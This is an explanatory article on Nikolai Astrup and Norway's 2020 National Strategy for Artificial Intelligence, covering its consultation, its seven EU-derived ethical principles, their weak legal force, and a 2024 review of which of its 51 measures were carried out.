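# Nikolai Astrup and Norway's 2020 National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence

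## Who is Nikolai Astrup, and how did Norway's AI strategy come about?

Nikolai Astrup (born 1978) is a Norwegian politician for the Conservative Party (Høyre) and has sat in the Storting, Norway's parliament, since October 2009. He was Norway's first Minister of Digitalisation, from 22 January 2019 to 24 January 2020. On 14 January 2020 he presented the National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence, the first AI strategy published by a Norwegian government. The strategy covered data, research, education, business, public services and what makes AI trustworthy. For the last of these, the government took seven ethical principles from an expert group of the European Commission.

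### Astrup's career

Astrup's background is more in European politics than in technology. He holds two degrees from the London School of Economics, in international relations and in European politics and governance, and he chaired Høyre's EU committee from 2008 to 2012, according to the Storting's biographical page, *Astrup, Nikolai (1978-)*. In the Storting he worked mostly on energy and the environment, then chaired the transport committee and, for three months, the finance committee.

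Astrup joined Prime Minister Erna Solberg's cabinet on 17 January 2018 as Minister of International Development. While in that post, he also sat on the UN's High-Level Panel on Digital Cooperation. When the Christian Democratic Party entered the government on 22 January 2019, Solberg gave him the new digitalisation post. He worked inside the Ministry of Local Government and Modernisation, alongside its minister, Monica Mæland. After the Progress Party left the government in January 2020, Astrup succeeded Mæland on 24 January and served until 14 October 2021. He therefore stayed in the ministry that had written the strategy, but Linda Hofstad Helleland took over the digital portfolio.

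Høyre has been in opposition since then. Astrup stood for the party leadership in October 2025, but withdrew the next month and backed Ine Eriksen Søreide. He has been second deputy leader of Høyre's group in the Storting since 25 February 2026. He also sits on the finance committee and is the party's finance spokesperson. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Høyre vil kutte oljepengebruken* quoted him in that role on the revised state budget. He chairs the Storting's delegation to the parliamentary committees of the European Free Trade Association (EFTA) and the European Economic Area (EEA). EU rules on technology reach Norway through the EEA.

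### A late start

Norway published its national AI strategy after Finland, Sweden and Denmark. NordForsk's *Annex 2*, a comparison from the Nordic research funding body, dates Finland's strategy to October 2017, Sweden's to May 2018 and Denmark's to March 2019. Before Astrup's strategy existed, the Norwegian Board of Technology, a public body that advises on new technology, complained that the government's long-term plan for research mentioned AI mainly as an example of digitalisation. Its director, Tore Tennøe, called Norway "far behind other countries", though he saw the chance to learn from those countries as an advantage.

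Norway also faced pressure from the EU. It joined a European initiative on AI on 7 December 2018, according to a timeline in Dalsmo's *Nasjonal AI-strategi* (2020). The EU wanted its member states, along with Norway and Switzerland, to have strategies with investment plans by mid-2019, a deadline Norway missed by about half a year.

Astrup announced the strategy at the Lerchendal conference on 5 February 2019, two weeks after taking office. The Norwegian Ministry of Local Government and Modernisation's press release, *Norwegian government to introduce a national strategy for artificial intelligence* (2019), followed on 8 February. It listed the planned topics, including research and education, the use of AI in public services, commercial opportunities, broadband and computing power, and ethics and data protection. As an example of what AI could do, Astrup cited a project at Oslo University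 Hospital that aimed to diagnose cancer more precisely than pathologists could at the time. He asked companies, public agencies, academics and NGOs for input and planned to finish the strategy within the year.

### What the consultation asked for

The ministry held a series of meetings and published the written submissions it received on the government's website. In March 2019 Astrup visited CAIR, the AI research centre at the University of Agder, where Goodwin (2019), in *Innspel til regjeringas arbeid med nasjonal strategi for kunstig intelligens*, asked for easier access to public data, more flexible research funding and more computing power. Goodwin also raised the idea that Norway might host an AI equivalent of CERN, the physics laboratory. The University of Oslo prepared *Første innspill til strategien for kunstig intelligens* (Universitetet i Oslo, 2019) for Astrup's visit on 1 April,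 when the research network NORA opened.

Juristforbundet's *Nasjonal strategi for kunstig intelligens* (2019), from a technology forum in the Norwegian lawyers' association, was one of the more concrete submissions. It warned that old laws unintentionally block AI. Norway's Road Traffic Act did not expressly ban driverless vehicles, but its rules presupposed a person in the driver's seat who adjusts the speed and stops for checks. Trials of self-driving buses in Stavanger and Oslo therefore needed a special act of parliament, because only a statute can grant an exemption from a statute. The lawyers suspected that many other laws contain the same assumption, and they asked for a committee to find them. They thought the requirement for a human should probably stay in statute where the human has to make an ethical choice. It could move into regulations, which are easier to change, where the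 human weighs incomplete information. The text could become technology-neutral where there is no reason to require a human.

They also asked the government to consider regulatory sandboxes, where organisations develop or test a new technology under a regulator's guidance or with temporary exemptions from the rules, for a few well-chosen areas. The lawyers wanted strict limits and an evaluation afterwards, particularly where ethics and privacy were involved.

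In *Innspill til nasjonal strategi for kunstig intelligens* (2019), Virke, an employers' organisation with 22,000 member businesses in trade and services, advised against writing a separate Norwegian framework for AI ethics. It proposed that Norway instead appoint an AI ethics committee, possibly modelled on the press's self-regulation body, to examine the EU's guidelines and check that they protected Norwegian values. Virke wanted broadly worded laws that would remain applicable as technology changed quickly, but it also raised the possibility of separate rules for riskier applications and asked whether great uncertainty might justify erring on the side of caution.

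Bodies concerned with rights and research ethics focused instead on safeguards and responsibility. Norway's national human rights body, Norges institusjon for menneskerettigheter, cited the case law of the European Court of Human Rights in *Innspill til regjeringens arbeid med strategi for kunstig intelligens* (2019). Under that case law, a state that takes a "pioneer role" with new technology bears a special responsibility for striking the right balance, so a government that wants to lead takes on greater duties. The institution concluded that the state must develop legal safeguards in step with its own use of AI. In *Innspill til nasjonal strategi for kunstig intelligens* (2019), NENT, the national research ethics committee for science and technology, wanted the authorities to require that responsibility can be traced when an AI system's decision goes wrong. It also called for systematic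 studies of the risks. It thought public debate could turn into "moral panic" over superintelligence, but that people seeking research money could just as easily play down the dangers.

It is hard to tell how much any of this influenced the ministry. In the finished document, the government promises to look for rules that hamper useful AI, and it favours sandboxes. It also adopts the EU's principles, as Virke had advised. But the ministry already had regulation and ethical guidelines on its list in February, before the consultation began.

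### From draft to launch

By autumn 2019 the ministry was in the final stage of work on the strategy. *Nasjonal strategi for kunstig intelligens* (Kommunal- og moderniseringsdepartementet, 2019) presented the work to a meeting of Skate, a council of public agency heads, on 16 October. The accompanying discussion note was exempt from public disclosure. In slides for the meeting, *Strategi for kunstig intelligens*, Hafskjold (2019), the official who received the written submissions, asked the agency heads about the definition of AI, the goals for responsible use, and measures on data and the Norwegian language. An inter-ministerial working group was then discussing the first draft. Hafskjold expected a new draft to go out for comment in November and the minister to have the strategy by Christmas, with a launch just after New Year "if everything goes to plan".

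Astrup presented the strategy on 14 January 2020, ten days before he moved to a different job. In his foreword, he thanked those who had contributed and mentioned meetings with employers' and employees' organisations about AI's effects on the labour market.

### What the document covers

The Norwegian Ministry of Local Government and Modernisation's *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* has five chapters. The first explains what AI is. The second, "A good basis for AI", covers data, language resources, regulation, networks and computing power. The third covers research, higher education and skills, and the fourth covers innovation in business and the public sector. The last, "Trustworthy AI", contains the ethical principles and a section on security.

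The strategy covers the civilian sector, public and private, but not defence. It has no fixed period because, the ministry explained, AI changes constantly, and the government would evaluate and adjust the strategy "at appropriate intervals". That is reasonable for a fast-moving field, but it left the strategy as a whole without an end date to measure it against. NordForsk observed that it also had no total budget. In 2023 Høyre, by then in opposition, still described it in *Neste steg for kunstig intelligens* as the only AI strategy that a Norwegian government had presented.

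In his foreword, Astrup conceded consumer applications to the United States and China. He argued that Norway's strength is that its industry and public sector are more digitalised than those of most other countries, and he named the process industry, green shipping, aquaculture and petroleum as fields where Norway leads the world. The ministry also cited public trust in business and government, a digitally competent population, cooperation between employers, unions and the state, and registry data that go back decades. Some of the strategy's examples are persuasive. Since 1995, oil companies on the Norwegian continental shelf have stored exploration data in a common repository, Diskos, on the idea that they should cooperate on storage and compete on interpretation. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs, which receives up to 6,000 reports a year from embassies and delegations, was already using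 machine learning to sort and search them.

People close to the field doubted that Norway was making use of these favourable conditions for AI. *Innspill til nasjonal strategi for kunstig intelligens*, from Abelia, the employers' association for technology companies, praised Norway's health data as among the most extensive in the world but said they had little value as long as hardly anyone could access them. Agencies stored data in incompatible formats, and data protection officers at different hospitals made contradictory demands. Oslo University Hospital had started a project on electronic consent to data sharing in 2010 and still had not put it into use. Seven weeks after the launch, Morten Dalsmo, an executive at the research institute SINTEF, judged Norway's AI effort too fragmented and too small, and warned that being world champion at adopting new technology was not enough.

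### Norway, the EEA and the EU expert group

Norway is not a member of the EU, but it belongs to the EEA with Iceland, Liechtenstein and the EU states, and through it adopts most of the EU's single market rules. After the EU adopts a law, the EEA Joint Committee, made up of the EU and the three non-EU states, must agree that the law is relevant to the EEA and add it to the EEA Agreement. Norway must then make it part of Norwegian law. Norwegian experts can advise while the EU prepares a law, but Norway has no vote on it.

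The first of these steps can be disputed. Juristforbundet wanted the government to push for the EU's 2019 directive on open public data to count as EEA-relevant, and recommended that Norway adopt equivalent rules either way. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entered Norwegian law this way in 2018, and the EU's later AI Act must do the same.

The strategy took its ethical principles from the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, which the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI published on 8 April 2019, while Astrup's consultation was under way. The Commission had set up the group in 2018, with 52 members from universities, companies and civil society. Astrup's government chose to follow the guidelines, although they have no legal force, even inside the EU, and the EEA agreement therefore did not oblige Norway to follow them.

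### What the strategy counts as AI

The definition of AI comes from the same group. Slides from the transport ministry, Samferdselsdepartementet (2019), show that the strategy's working group was already using the European Commission's version by April 2019. In the final document, AI systems "act in the physical or digital dimension" and perceive their environment, interpret the information and decide on the best action to reach a given goal. Some can also adapt by analysing how their earlier actions affected the environment.

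This broad definition covers machine learning, machine reasoning (such as planning and search) and parts of robotics. It includes the "narrow" systems of the time, which performed single tasks such as recognising images, and artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that resembles human intelligence. In 2020 the ministry considered such AI "still a long way" off.

For public administration, the more practical boundary is between rule-based systems and machine learning. In a rule-based system, people write rules of the form "if x happens, then do y". A benefits agency might program a computer to pay child benefit if the child is under a certain age and lives in Norway. Many such conditions can form a large decision tree, but an official can still trace a refusal to the condition the applicant failed to meet. Much of the automated casework in Norway's public sector worked like this. Whether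 such a system counts as AI under the strategy depends partly on how complex its rules are. The ministry set no threshold, so two agencies with similar systems could reasonably disagree about whether they were using AI.

In machine learning, an algorithm derives rules from data, rather than having people write them, and builds a mathematical model that makes decisions about new cases. For example, a tax authority could give the algorithm thousands of old returns, each labeled for whether it contained errors, and let it find the patterns associated with errors. This is supervised learning, because the examples include the answers. In unsupervised learning, the algorithm has to find patterns without being given answers. In reinforcement learning, it improves through feedback on its decisions. The ministry described that feedback as coming from a user or operator, which is narrower than the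 usual meaning, since it can also come from a game score or a simulator.

When a system learns rules from data, people may be unable to read those rules afterwards. With some deep learning, the kind of machine learning behind most image and speech recognition, no one can explain why a particular input led to a particular result. The ministry used the common term "black box" for such systems. NENT had pointed out in its submission that black boxes often perform better than systems open to inspection, so researchers sometimes have to choose between quality and openness. It wanted them to justify that choice in public and to aim for "glass boxes". For an agency that must give citizens reasons for its decisions, the choice is a legal problem as well as a technical one.

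## What does the strategy ask of trustworthy AI, and how closely does it follow the EU?

The strategy's last chapter, *Trustworthy AI*, condenses the EU expert group's 40 pages of guidelines into seven short paragraphs. The group started from four ethical principles (respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability), derived seven "requirements" from them, and turned each requirement into questions that a developer can answer about a particular system. From this framework, Norway took the seven requirements and called them principles. It also adopted the group's view that trustworthy AI must be lawful, ethical and robust.

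Leaving out the questions was a loss, because a Norwegian developer who read only the strategy learned what to aim for but very little about how to check whether they had achieved it. Smuha (2019), in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, explained that the group, which she coordinated, wanted more than another list of principles because such a list could become "an empty PR-exercise". The ministry did have an excuse. According to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), organisations were trying out the questions until 1 December 2019, and the group did not finish the list until July 2020.

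### The seven principles

The first principle is human autonomy and control. AI must strengthen people's rights and freedoms, and people must take part in decision-making at all stages, to assure quality and give feedback. The ministry called this "human-in-the-loop", which is one of three forms of oversight in the EU guidelines. A human in the loop can intervene in every decision the system makes. A human "on the loop" can intervene during design and monitors the system in operation. A human "in command" oversees the system's wider effects and decides whether and when to use it. The expert group added that intervention in every decision is often neither possible nor desirable. Norway's strategy includes only the strictest form and omits that warning. Intervention in every decision is practical for a doctor checking scans that an algorithm has read, but not for bank employees approving every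 card payment that passes a fraud filter.

Under the same principle, people must have the right "not to be subject to automated processing" when the system's decision significantly affects them. Article 22 of the GDPR grants a similar but narrower right. It covers only decisions based *solely* on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects, so it doesn't apply when a system advises an official who makes the real decision. It also doesn't apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, when a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or when the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand that a human step in and can contest the decision.

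The expert group kept the word "solely" in its version of this right, but the ministry dropped it and mentioned no exceptions. Read literally, the ministry's wording would let a parent refuse to have a computer decide on child benefit even where a statute allows it. The ministry can hardly have meant that, since it argued elsewhere in the strategy that automated decisions could build trust by applying obligations more consistently. The principle looks like a loose summary rather than a new right, and the GDPR would govern any dispute.

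Systems must also be safe and technically robust, which means that they behave as intended and that developers minimise the risk of unexpected harm. Norway copied the group's references to accuracy, reliability and reproducibility, but left out the fallback plan for when something goes wrong, such as handing the case to a person. It also left out resistance to attack here, but the ministry covered this in its section on security, warning that manipulation can sometimes have far worse consequences for an AI system than for a conventional one.

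The Norwegian privacy principle is little more than a reminder to developers to obey the GDPR. The EU requirement, "privacy and data governance", also covers data quality and access. Perhaps by accident, Norway's principle is broader in one way, since it applies to personal data and to other "data that affects humans". For example, an insurer might set prices using anonymous neighbourhood statistics, which the GDPR does not cover. The ministry did not explain how the insurer should follow the GDPR for data outside its scope.

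Norway's transparency principle is stricter than the EU's. Klöver and Fanta report in *No red lines* that under the EU guidelines, people should be able to demand an explanation when a system has a decisive impact on their lives. Norway set no such threshold, so anyone affected by a decision, including a company, must have the opportunity to learn how the system reached it. People must also have the right to know whether they are dealing with a machine. But the ministry left out the EU demand that users learn what the system can and cannot do.

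Under the principle of inclusion and equal treatment, developers should remove discriminatory bias when they collect data, if possible, and afterwards monitor and correct the system's decisions. The ministry's examples of bias were an algorithm trained only on dogs playing with balls, which may classify an animal without a ball as not a dog, and a face recognition system trained on one ethnic group, which has the same flaw with more serious consequences. Norway omitted the EU's provisions that people with disabilities should be able to use the system and that those affected by it should take part throughout its life.

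Norway's wording is hardest to satisfy in the sixth principle, benefit to society and the environment. The European Commission's summary asks developers to consider a system's social impact carefully, and mentions future generations and other living beings. Norway's shorter text requires that AI have "no adverse effects on institutions, democracy or society at large". Few useful technologies could meet that requirement. For example, a system that makes a tax office more efficient may also lead it to close its branch in a small town.

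Accountability, finally, requires mechanisms that assign responsibility for an AI system and its results, before and after deployment. Under the Norwegian strategy, *all* AI systems should be auditable, whereas the Commission's summary stresses auditing "especially in critical applications". But the EU requirement also includes accessible redress for people who are harmed, while the Norwegian chapter includes only ways to report unjust effects. This is a significant cut, because reporting a wrong decision does not by itself put the harm right.

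### Closest to Brussels among the Nordic countries

Norway had a chance to influence the guidelines before adopting them. Smuha notes that the expert group discussed its draft with a group of national officials, including Norwegians, on 22 January 2019, the day Astrup became digitalisation minister.

In Larsson, Ingram Bogusz and Andersson Schwarz's *Human-Centred AI in the EU* (2020), Frans af Malmborg, a doctoral student in public administration at the University of Agder, searched the Nordic countries' AI policy documents for words typical of the EU's approach. He found 141 in Norway's strategy, more than in any other. "Trustworthy" appears 25 times in the Norwegian document and four times in all the others together. Officials he interviewed also linked the strategy to the EU's approach. One described the EU's coordinated plan as "a kind of order" for a strategy covering certain areas,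 and said Norway's covered them. Larsson and colleagues also single out Norway and Portugal as countries that explicitly adopted parts of the guidelines.

The word counts exaggerate the difference, though. As af Malmborg acknowledges, Norway published last, and some of the other documents came out before the EU had any guidelines to copy. The counts also depend on which word is chosen. In another chapter of the same book, Stephen Cory Robinson of Linköping University counted every word beginning with "trust" and found 40 in Norway's strategy and 41 in Finland's much longer one, compared with six in Denmark's and two in Sweden's. The interviews are therefore better evidence of EU influence than the counts.

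Robinson also compared what the governments wrote. Finland's document questioned whether people need transparent algorithms, since they trust the mobile network without understanding it. Sweden's was so vague that he called it an example of "what not to do". He praised Norway for explaining the technology clearly and for being the only one of the four to discuss synthetic data, which are artificial records with the same statistical properties as real ones. He also credited Norway with explaining how it would enforce trustworthy AI, but this is too generous. Af Malmborg was more careful, pointing to research on "decoupling", the gap between how organisations describe themselves and what they do. He thought it too early to know whether Norway would do what its strategy said.

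### When the principles conflict

The ministry accepted that a system may be unable to satisfy all seven principles at once. It adopted the expert group's rule that whoever makes a trade-off must do so methodically, give reasons and document the decision. Under the same rule, if no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, the system should not be developed or used in its current form.

Smuha writes that the group added this guidance after commenters on its draft asked what to do when requirements clash. The group also stated that some rights, such as human dignity, are absolute and may not be weighed against other interests, but Norway left that sentence out. The ministry did not name anyone to judge whether a trade-off is acceptable or to receive the documentation. So in practice the organisation that wants the system decides, and anyone who disagrees has to find out that the documentation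 exists.

The Norwegian Government focused on two conflicts. The first is that machine learning often needs a lot of data, but the GDPR's principle of data minimisation allows an organisation to collect only the personal data it needs for its purpose. The ministry advised starting with a relevant sample that is large enough, instead of everything available, and considering anonymised data, synthetic data or encryption. This is sensible advice, but a developer often cannot know how much data is enough before training the model.

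The other conflict is between deep learning and explainability. The ministry wrote that where explanations are important, a different method "might be more appropriate". That wording is weaker than the transparency principle, under which decisions *must* be explainable. (Robinson's chapter reverses the ministry's advice, saying that Norway recommended deep learning for such cases.) The ministry also put hope in "explainable AI", research into methods that show which data influenced a result and how much. It distinguished this from publishing the code or the full dataset, which could violate intellectual property or privacy law. It added that most AI systems are not black boxes, which would limit the problem. That was plausible in 2020, but the language models most people now think of as AI are all deep learning systems.

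### An illustration: checking where students live

The chapter does not assess any real system against the principles. A case from Norway's State Educational Loan Fund can serve as an example, though neither the ministry nor the Fund made the assessment that follows.

Norwegian students who live away from their parents can have part of their loan turned into a grant, so the Fund checks whether they do. In 2018 it asked 25,000 students for documentation, 15,000 of them selected by machine learning and 10,000 at random. Machine learning was twice as effective as random selection at finding students who could not document where they lived.

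The model was used to select whom to ask for papers, not to decide who would lose a grant. If an official then assessed the papers, Article 22 would probably not apply. Norway's broader principle might apply if being selected counts as a significant effect, but having to send in a rental contract is a fairly small burden. Both rules would be more likely to apply if a computer automatically cancelled the grant of anyone who failed to reply.

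Privacy would require the Fund to justify each type of information in the model. It could easily justify using a student's age and the distance between the parents' home and the university, but not a student's medical history. Under the transparency principle, selected students should be able to learn that an algorithm chose them and roughly why. But a precise explanation would also help cheats avoid selection, so the Fund could describe the main factors without giving their weights, and record its reasons.

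The random group is the most valuable part of the design for both accuracy and equal treatment. The Fund needed it to establish that the model was twice as good as chance. It also shows how common undocumented cases are among, for example, students with immigrant parents, so the Fund can check whether the model selects them more often than the facts justify. A model trained only on cases that earlier models selected would never learn to find the ones they missed.

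The Fund found fewer cases because it chose some students at random. If the model had selected all 25,000 students and remained just as accurate, the Fund would have found a quarter more cases. The gain would probably have been smaller, because the model would have had to select less suspicious students as well. The principles support keeping the random group, but they don't specify how large it should be or how many missed cases are acceptable for the sake of fairness. The Fund could also have abolished the group, written down its reasons, and claimed to have followed the trade-off rule.

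### How much force do the principles have?

The word "must" recurs throughout the principles, but the measures that follow are much softer. The Norwegian Government would "encourage" AI built on ethical principles, "encourage" industry to set up its own standards, labels or certification, and "encourage" universities and colleges to consider teaching privacy and ethics. It would also take part in international work and stimulate public debate. The most concrete of the seven commitments was to establish Digital Clearinghouse Norway, a forum for the consumer protection, competition and data protection authorities.

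The government left supervision to existing regulators, which it "expected" to have the competence and authority to oversee AI in their fields. Regulators can hire skilled staff, but their legal powers have to come from the Storting. The chapter created no new duty for developers and no penalty for ignoring a principle, so a regulator could act only where the conduct also broke an existing law, such as the GDPR or the ban on discrimination. The only statutory duty of care for ethics the ministry could cite applies to researchers and research institutions, not to the companies and agencies that deploy AI.

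The Norwegian Ministry of Local Government and Modernisation made one firmer promise in the strategy's summary, writing that there "will be requirements" for transparency and accountability in new public administration systems that use AI. This promise did not yet impose any requirements, and it did not cover private companies.

Despite the soft approach, Datatilsynet, the Norwegian Data Protection Authority, welcomed the strategy's emphasis on privacy on the day of the launch, according to MLex's *Norwegian data watchdog welcomes privacy safeguards in national AI strategy* (2020). It also looked forward to the regulatory sandbox the government planned to place within it.

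### The dispute over voluntary ethics

Some of the sharpest criticism of the EU guidelines came from inside the expert group. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, and a colleague were assigned to draft "red lines", things Europe should never do with AI. According to Klöver and Fanta, these included research on autonomous weapons, scoring citizens, automatically identifying people by their faces, and AI that conceals what it is. Metzinger told them that industry representatives had pushed to delete the term "red lines", and the final text uses "concerns" and "tensions" instead. Klöver and Fanta count 26 of the group's 52 members as representatives of companies or their lobby groups, and only four as experts in ethics.

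Metzinger called the outcome "ethics washing", meaning that companies keep an ethics debate going to delay or prevent laws. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, also a member, thought voluntary guidelines were "far too little". Haggstrom (2019), who had helped Metzinger with text that the group did not use, shared the disappointment in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. In the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, Metzinger described the guidelines as a compromise he was not proud of, but also as the best in the world on the subject. He considered the phrase "trustworthy AI" nonsense, because only people can be trustworthy. The final guidelines, however, apply the term to the people and organisations around a system as well as the machine.

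Smuha defended the group, though she was not neutral because she had coordinated it. The Commission had asked for non-binding guidelines, and an expert group has no power to make law. She argued that ethics and law are both necessary and that neither can replace the other. Her best evidence is the group's second report, from June 2019, which urged the EU to consider mandatory traceability, auditing and advance oversight for AI that could significantly affect people's lives. A group trying to prevent regulation would probably not have written that. She also pointed out that the group worked by consensus, so no faction could impose its views. But consensus also allowed any faction to block a proposal, which may be why the red lines were dropped.

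Industry was not responsible for every deletion. The group argued until the last hour of its last meeting about whether to include the long-term risks of artificial general intelligence, and Smuha says members often did not divide by affiliation. Klöver and Fanta's account supports her, since they report that two academics, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to leave if the section stayed. Only a footnote on the subject remained, and Norway's ethics chapter does not have even that. The chapter does ask how to limit the autonomy of AI systems, but there it cites only Isaac Asimov's science fiction.

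Smuha's defence works less well for Norway than for the EU. The EU group paired voluntary principles with a call to consider binding rules. Astrup's government adopted the principles as its own and, for binding rules, promised to take part in the EU's work on a regulatory framework. It expected that framework to build on the same guidelines, and the EU did later use the seven requirements as a basis for duties in the AI Act. But until such duties reached Norwegian law through the EEA, a company in Norway could ignore any principle that existing law did not cover.

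## What did the strategy promise, and what was done?

Only a small part of the strategy is about ethics. Of its 51 measures, 42 concern more practical matters such as data, computing power, research, skills and innovation. They are listed under the words "The Government will", but many promise less than that phrase suggests. Six begin with "consider", and five promise a white paper, which is a government policy report to the Storting.

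### Data, language and computing power

The government wanted companies to share more data but preferred that they do so voluntarily, particularly where both sides would gain. If companies saw no value in sharing but the public would benefit, the authorities could help and, if necessary, make sharing compulsory. The Norwegian Ministry of Local Government and Modernisation admitted that voluntary sharing can be hard to achieve. It noted that public agencies had seldom demanded data when awarding contracts or licences, and promised to consider where they might do so.

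The government promised a resource centre for data the state already held, based in the Norwegian Digitalisation Agency and with expertise in both law and technology. The government's most ambitious data project was a health analysis platform, a national system that would give researchers easier access to health data. The law was an obstacle here too. A hospital could get an exemption from patient confidentiality to develop an AI tool in a research project, but the exemption no longer applied once doctors used the tool to treat patients.

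The language measures look far-sighted now. Speech recognition and text analysis in Norwegian need large amounts of Norwegian text and speech, including dialects, and much less material exists in the Sami languages. The government said it would recommend that agencies deposit their texts in Språkbanken, the National Library's collection of language data, and would write contract clauses giving the state rights to the language data that translation services produce.

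The government promised a broadband bill and a rapid rollout of 5G, which the operator Telia planned to make nationwide by 2023. It made a weaker promise on computing power, undertaking only to consider staying in EuroHPC, the European supercomputing partnership. Norway's own machines were too small for some fields, such as astrophysics and marine research, and international centres could have up to 100 times their capacity.

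### Research, skills and public services

The largest sum in the strategy for AI research had already been allocated. Between 2015 and 2019 the Research Council of Norway gave about NOK 1.3 billion to AI, robotics and big data. Almost NOK 400 million of this went to research infrastructure and over NOK 240 million to innovation projects in industry. The council had no programme specifically for AI. The government promised to strengthen basic computing research and to complete an existing plan for more technology funding.

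The government also wanted a research partnership with the private sector, inspired by Sweden's WASP programme. The Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation funds WASP, which had a budget of SEK 3 billion up to 2026 and aimed to train at least 400 new PhDs, at least 100 of them in industry. The Norwegian government could only encourage private donations on that scale. The closest Norwegian example in the strategy was an AI lab in Trondheim that began with about NOK 50 million from the telecom company Telenor.

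Universities planned to offer over 350 more study places in AI, robotics and data science from 2020 than in 2017. The ministry had to ask the institutions for such figures because the official statistics were not detailed enough, and it promised to improve the statistics. The Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) would offer everyone else a Norwegian version of Elements of AI, a free online course from Finland.

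Four days before the launch, Astrup challenged employers to put their staff through the course. According to Telenor, he wanted more than 100,000 Norwegians to complete it, a target that the strategy did not include. In the course's first 18 months, more than 230,000 people registered worldwide, but only 15 to 20 per cent finished. At that completion rate, Norway would have needed at least half a million registrations to reach the target, or about one for every ten inhabitants.

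The government promised public agencies guidance on responsible AI, opportunities to share experience with each other and a programme to connect them with start-ups. Norwegian public bodies bought goods and services worth more than NOK 500 billion a year, mostly without discussing new solutions with suppliers first. The ministry wanted public bodies to describe their needs instead of specifying a product, which would give young companies a better chance.

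### No new money for AI

The government mentioned increased funding for technology research and further education, but the strategy did not commit any specific sum of new money to AI. Norwegian companies could use SkatteFUNN, a general tax deduction for research and development, whereas Swedish companies could apply for up to SEK 500,000 to start their first AI project. Finland had allocated EUR 100 million over four years to its AI Business Programme, according to NordForsk.

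General funding schemes can work well because they make AI projects compete with other good ideas. According to a 2019 calculation, AI, robotics and big data already received over 40 per cent of the Research Council's computing funds. But the strategy had no budget, so each ministry had to find money for its own measures, and those that nobody considered urgent were easy to postpone.

### The score in 2024

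By September 2024 a Labour government was in office, and a new Ministry of Digitalisation and Public Governance was responsible for the strategy. In a list for parliament, Stortinget's *Status tiltak fra KI-strategi 2020 (per september 2024)* (2024), the ministry classed 31 of the 51 measures as followed up, 18 as in progress, one as stopped and one as not begun.

| Part of the strategy | Measures | Followed up | In progress | Stopped | Not begun |
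|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data, language, regulation and infrastructure | 24 | 16 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Research, education and skills | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Innovation in business and the public sector | 8 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Trustworthy AI and security | 9 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 51 | 31 | 18 | 1 | 1 |

The strategy had some clear successes. The resource centre for data sharing opened in 2021, the Storting passed the broadband act in 2020, and the state auctioned 5G frequencies in 2021. Norway joined the EU's digital programme and stayed in EuroHPC. Datatilsynet's sandbox was still running. The government also delivered all five promised white papers, though these were fairly easy to deliver.

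The measure that was stopped was the health analysis platform. The ministry attributed this to the Schrems II judgment of July 2020, in which the EU's highest court struck down the main arrangement for sending personal data from the EU to the United States and tightened the conditions for other transfers. The replacement plan relied on existing data services at three universities and put the national health registries under the Norwegian Institute of Public Health. The Storting did amend two health laws in June 2021 to make it easier to use health data for cooperation, learning and AI.

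The measure that had not been started was guidance on who owns what when an agency and a company develop AI together. The strategy had described a British example, in which Google DeepMind would own a system for detecting eye disease and the partner hospital could use it free for a fixed number of years. In 2024 the ministry gave as its reason that the public sector was still at an early stage with AI. But the guidance would be most useful at that stage, before agencies have signed away their rights.

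The measures on trustworthy AI did worst, with only three of nine followed up. The firm promise to require transparency and accountability in new public systems was still in progress, as the ministry was considering changes to the Public Administration Act. Three of the six promises only to "consider" something were also unfinished after more than four and a half years.

### How generous was the scoring?

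The ministry sometimes counted a measure as followed up even when little remained of it. Startoff, a programme connecting start-ups with public agencies, began in January 2021 and closed in 2023. An agreement with the University of Oslo on plain legal language ended on 1 January 2024. Read literally, these scores are defensible, because the government had promised to establish Startoff and continue the agreement, and for some years it did.

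The evidence for the WASP-style partnership is weaker. The ministry cited an April 2024 strategy for increasing business investment in research, which may be useful but is a general strategy, not a research partnership. The ministry named no Norwegian counterpart to WASP.

It also claimed to have followed up the promise to review regulations that hamper useful AI. A working group had examined whether Norway needed AI rules beyond those in the EU's AI Act. That was nearly the reverse of the promise, which was to find existing rules that stood in the way, as the lawyers' association had asked in 2019. Norway's auditors concluded that nobody had carried out the promised review. The ministry told them that each ministry and agency had to assess the need for a review, and that the strategy did not call for a broad one.

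Two of the successes on trustworthy AI are also weakly documented. The ministry counted the promise to encourage ethical AI as followed up partly because the strategy itself contained the seven principles. For Digital Clearinghouse Norway, the regulators' forum, the ministry cited only a white paper from before the strategy and the Storting's response to that paper. Those documents don't establish that the forum exists, though it may well exist.

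The ministry was strict in at least one case, listing help for small businesses as in progress although two innovation hubs were already operating. If only the partnership and the legal review are reclassified, 29 measures still count as followed up, which is more than half. The larger weakness is that the ministry scored measures on whether it had acted, and seldom on whether they had worked. It counted Elements of AI as followed up because NTNU offered the course, but gave no figure for how many people had finished it.

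### What the auditors found

The National Audit Office of Norway's *The use of artificial intelligence in the central government* (2024) provides some of the missing evidence on results, through a survey of about 200 government agencies and state-owned companies covering 2018 to 2023. Fewer than half had any experience of developing or using AI, and fewer than a fifth of the rest planned to adopt it. These figures are low given that the survey used the strategy's broad definition of AI, under which simple software bots could count. However, the survey excluded ordinary use of ready-made tools such as ChatGPT.

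Data remained a problem despite the measures the ministry had marked as completed. About half of the respondents in a more detailed survey said poor access to data or low data quality had been a challenge. Only an estimated quarter of the agencies covered by the government's data-sharing rules met the requirements for the national data catalogue.

The auditors also found that agencies followed the ethical principles unevenly. More than 60 per cent had used written guidelines on data processing and privacy when developing AI, but fewer than half had guidelines on testing for bias. In the four systems they studied closely, the auditors found few tests for bias and no analysis of whether the systems worked equally well for different groups. The agencies reasoned that everyone went through the same calculation and a person made the final decision. But the same calculation can be less accurate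 for some groups, and an official who trusts the system may repeat its mistakes.

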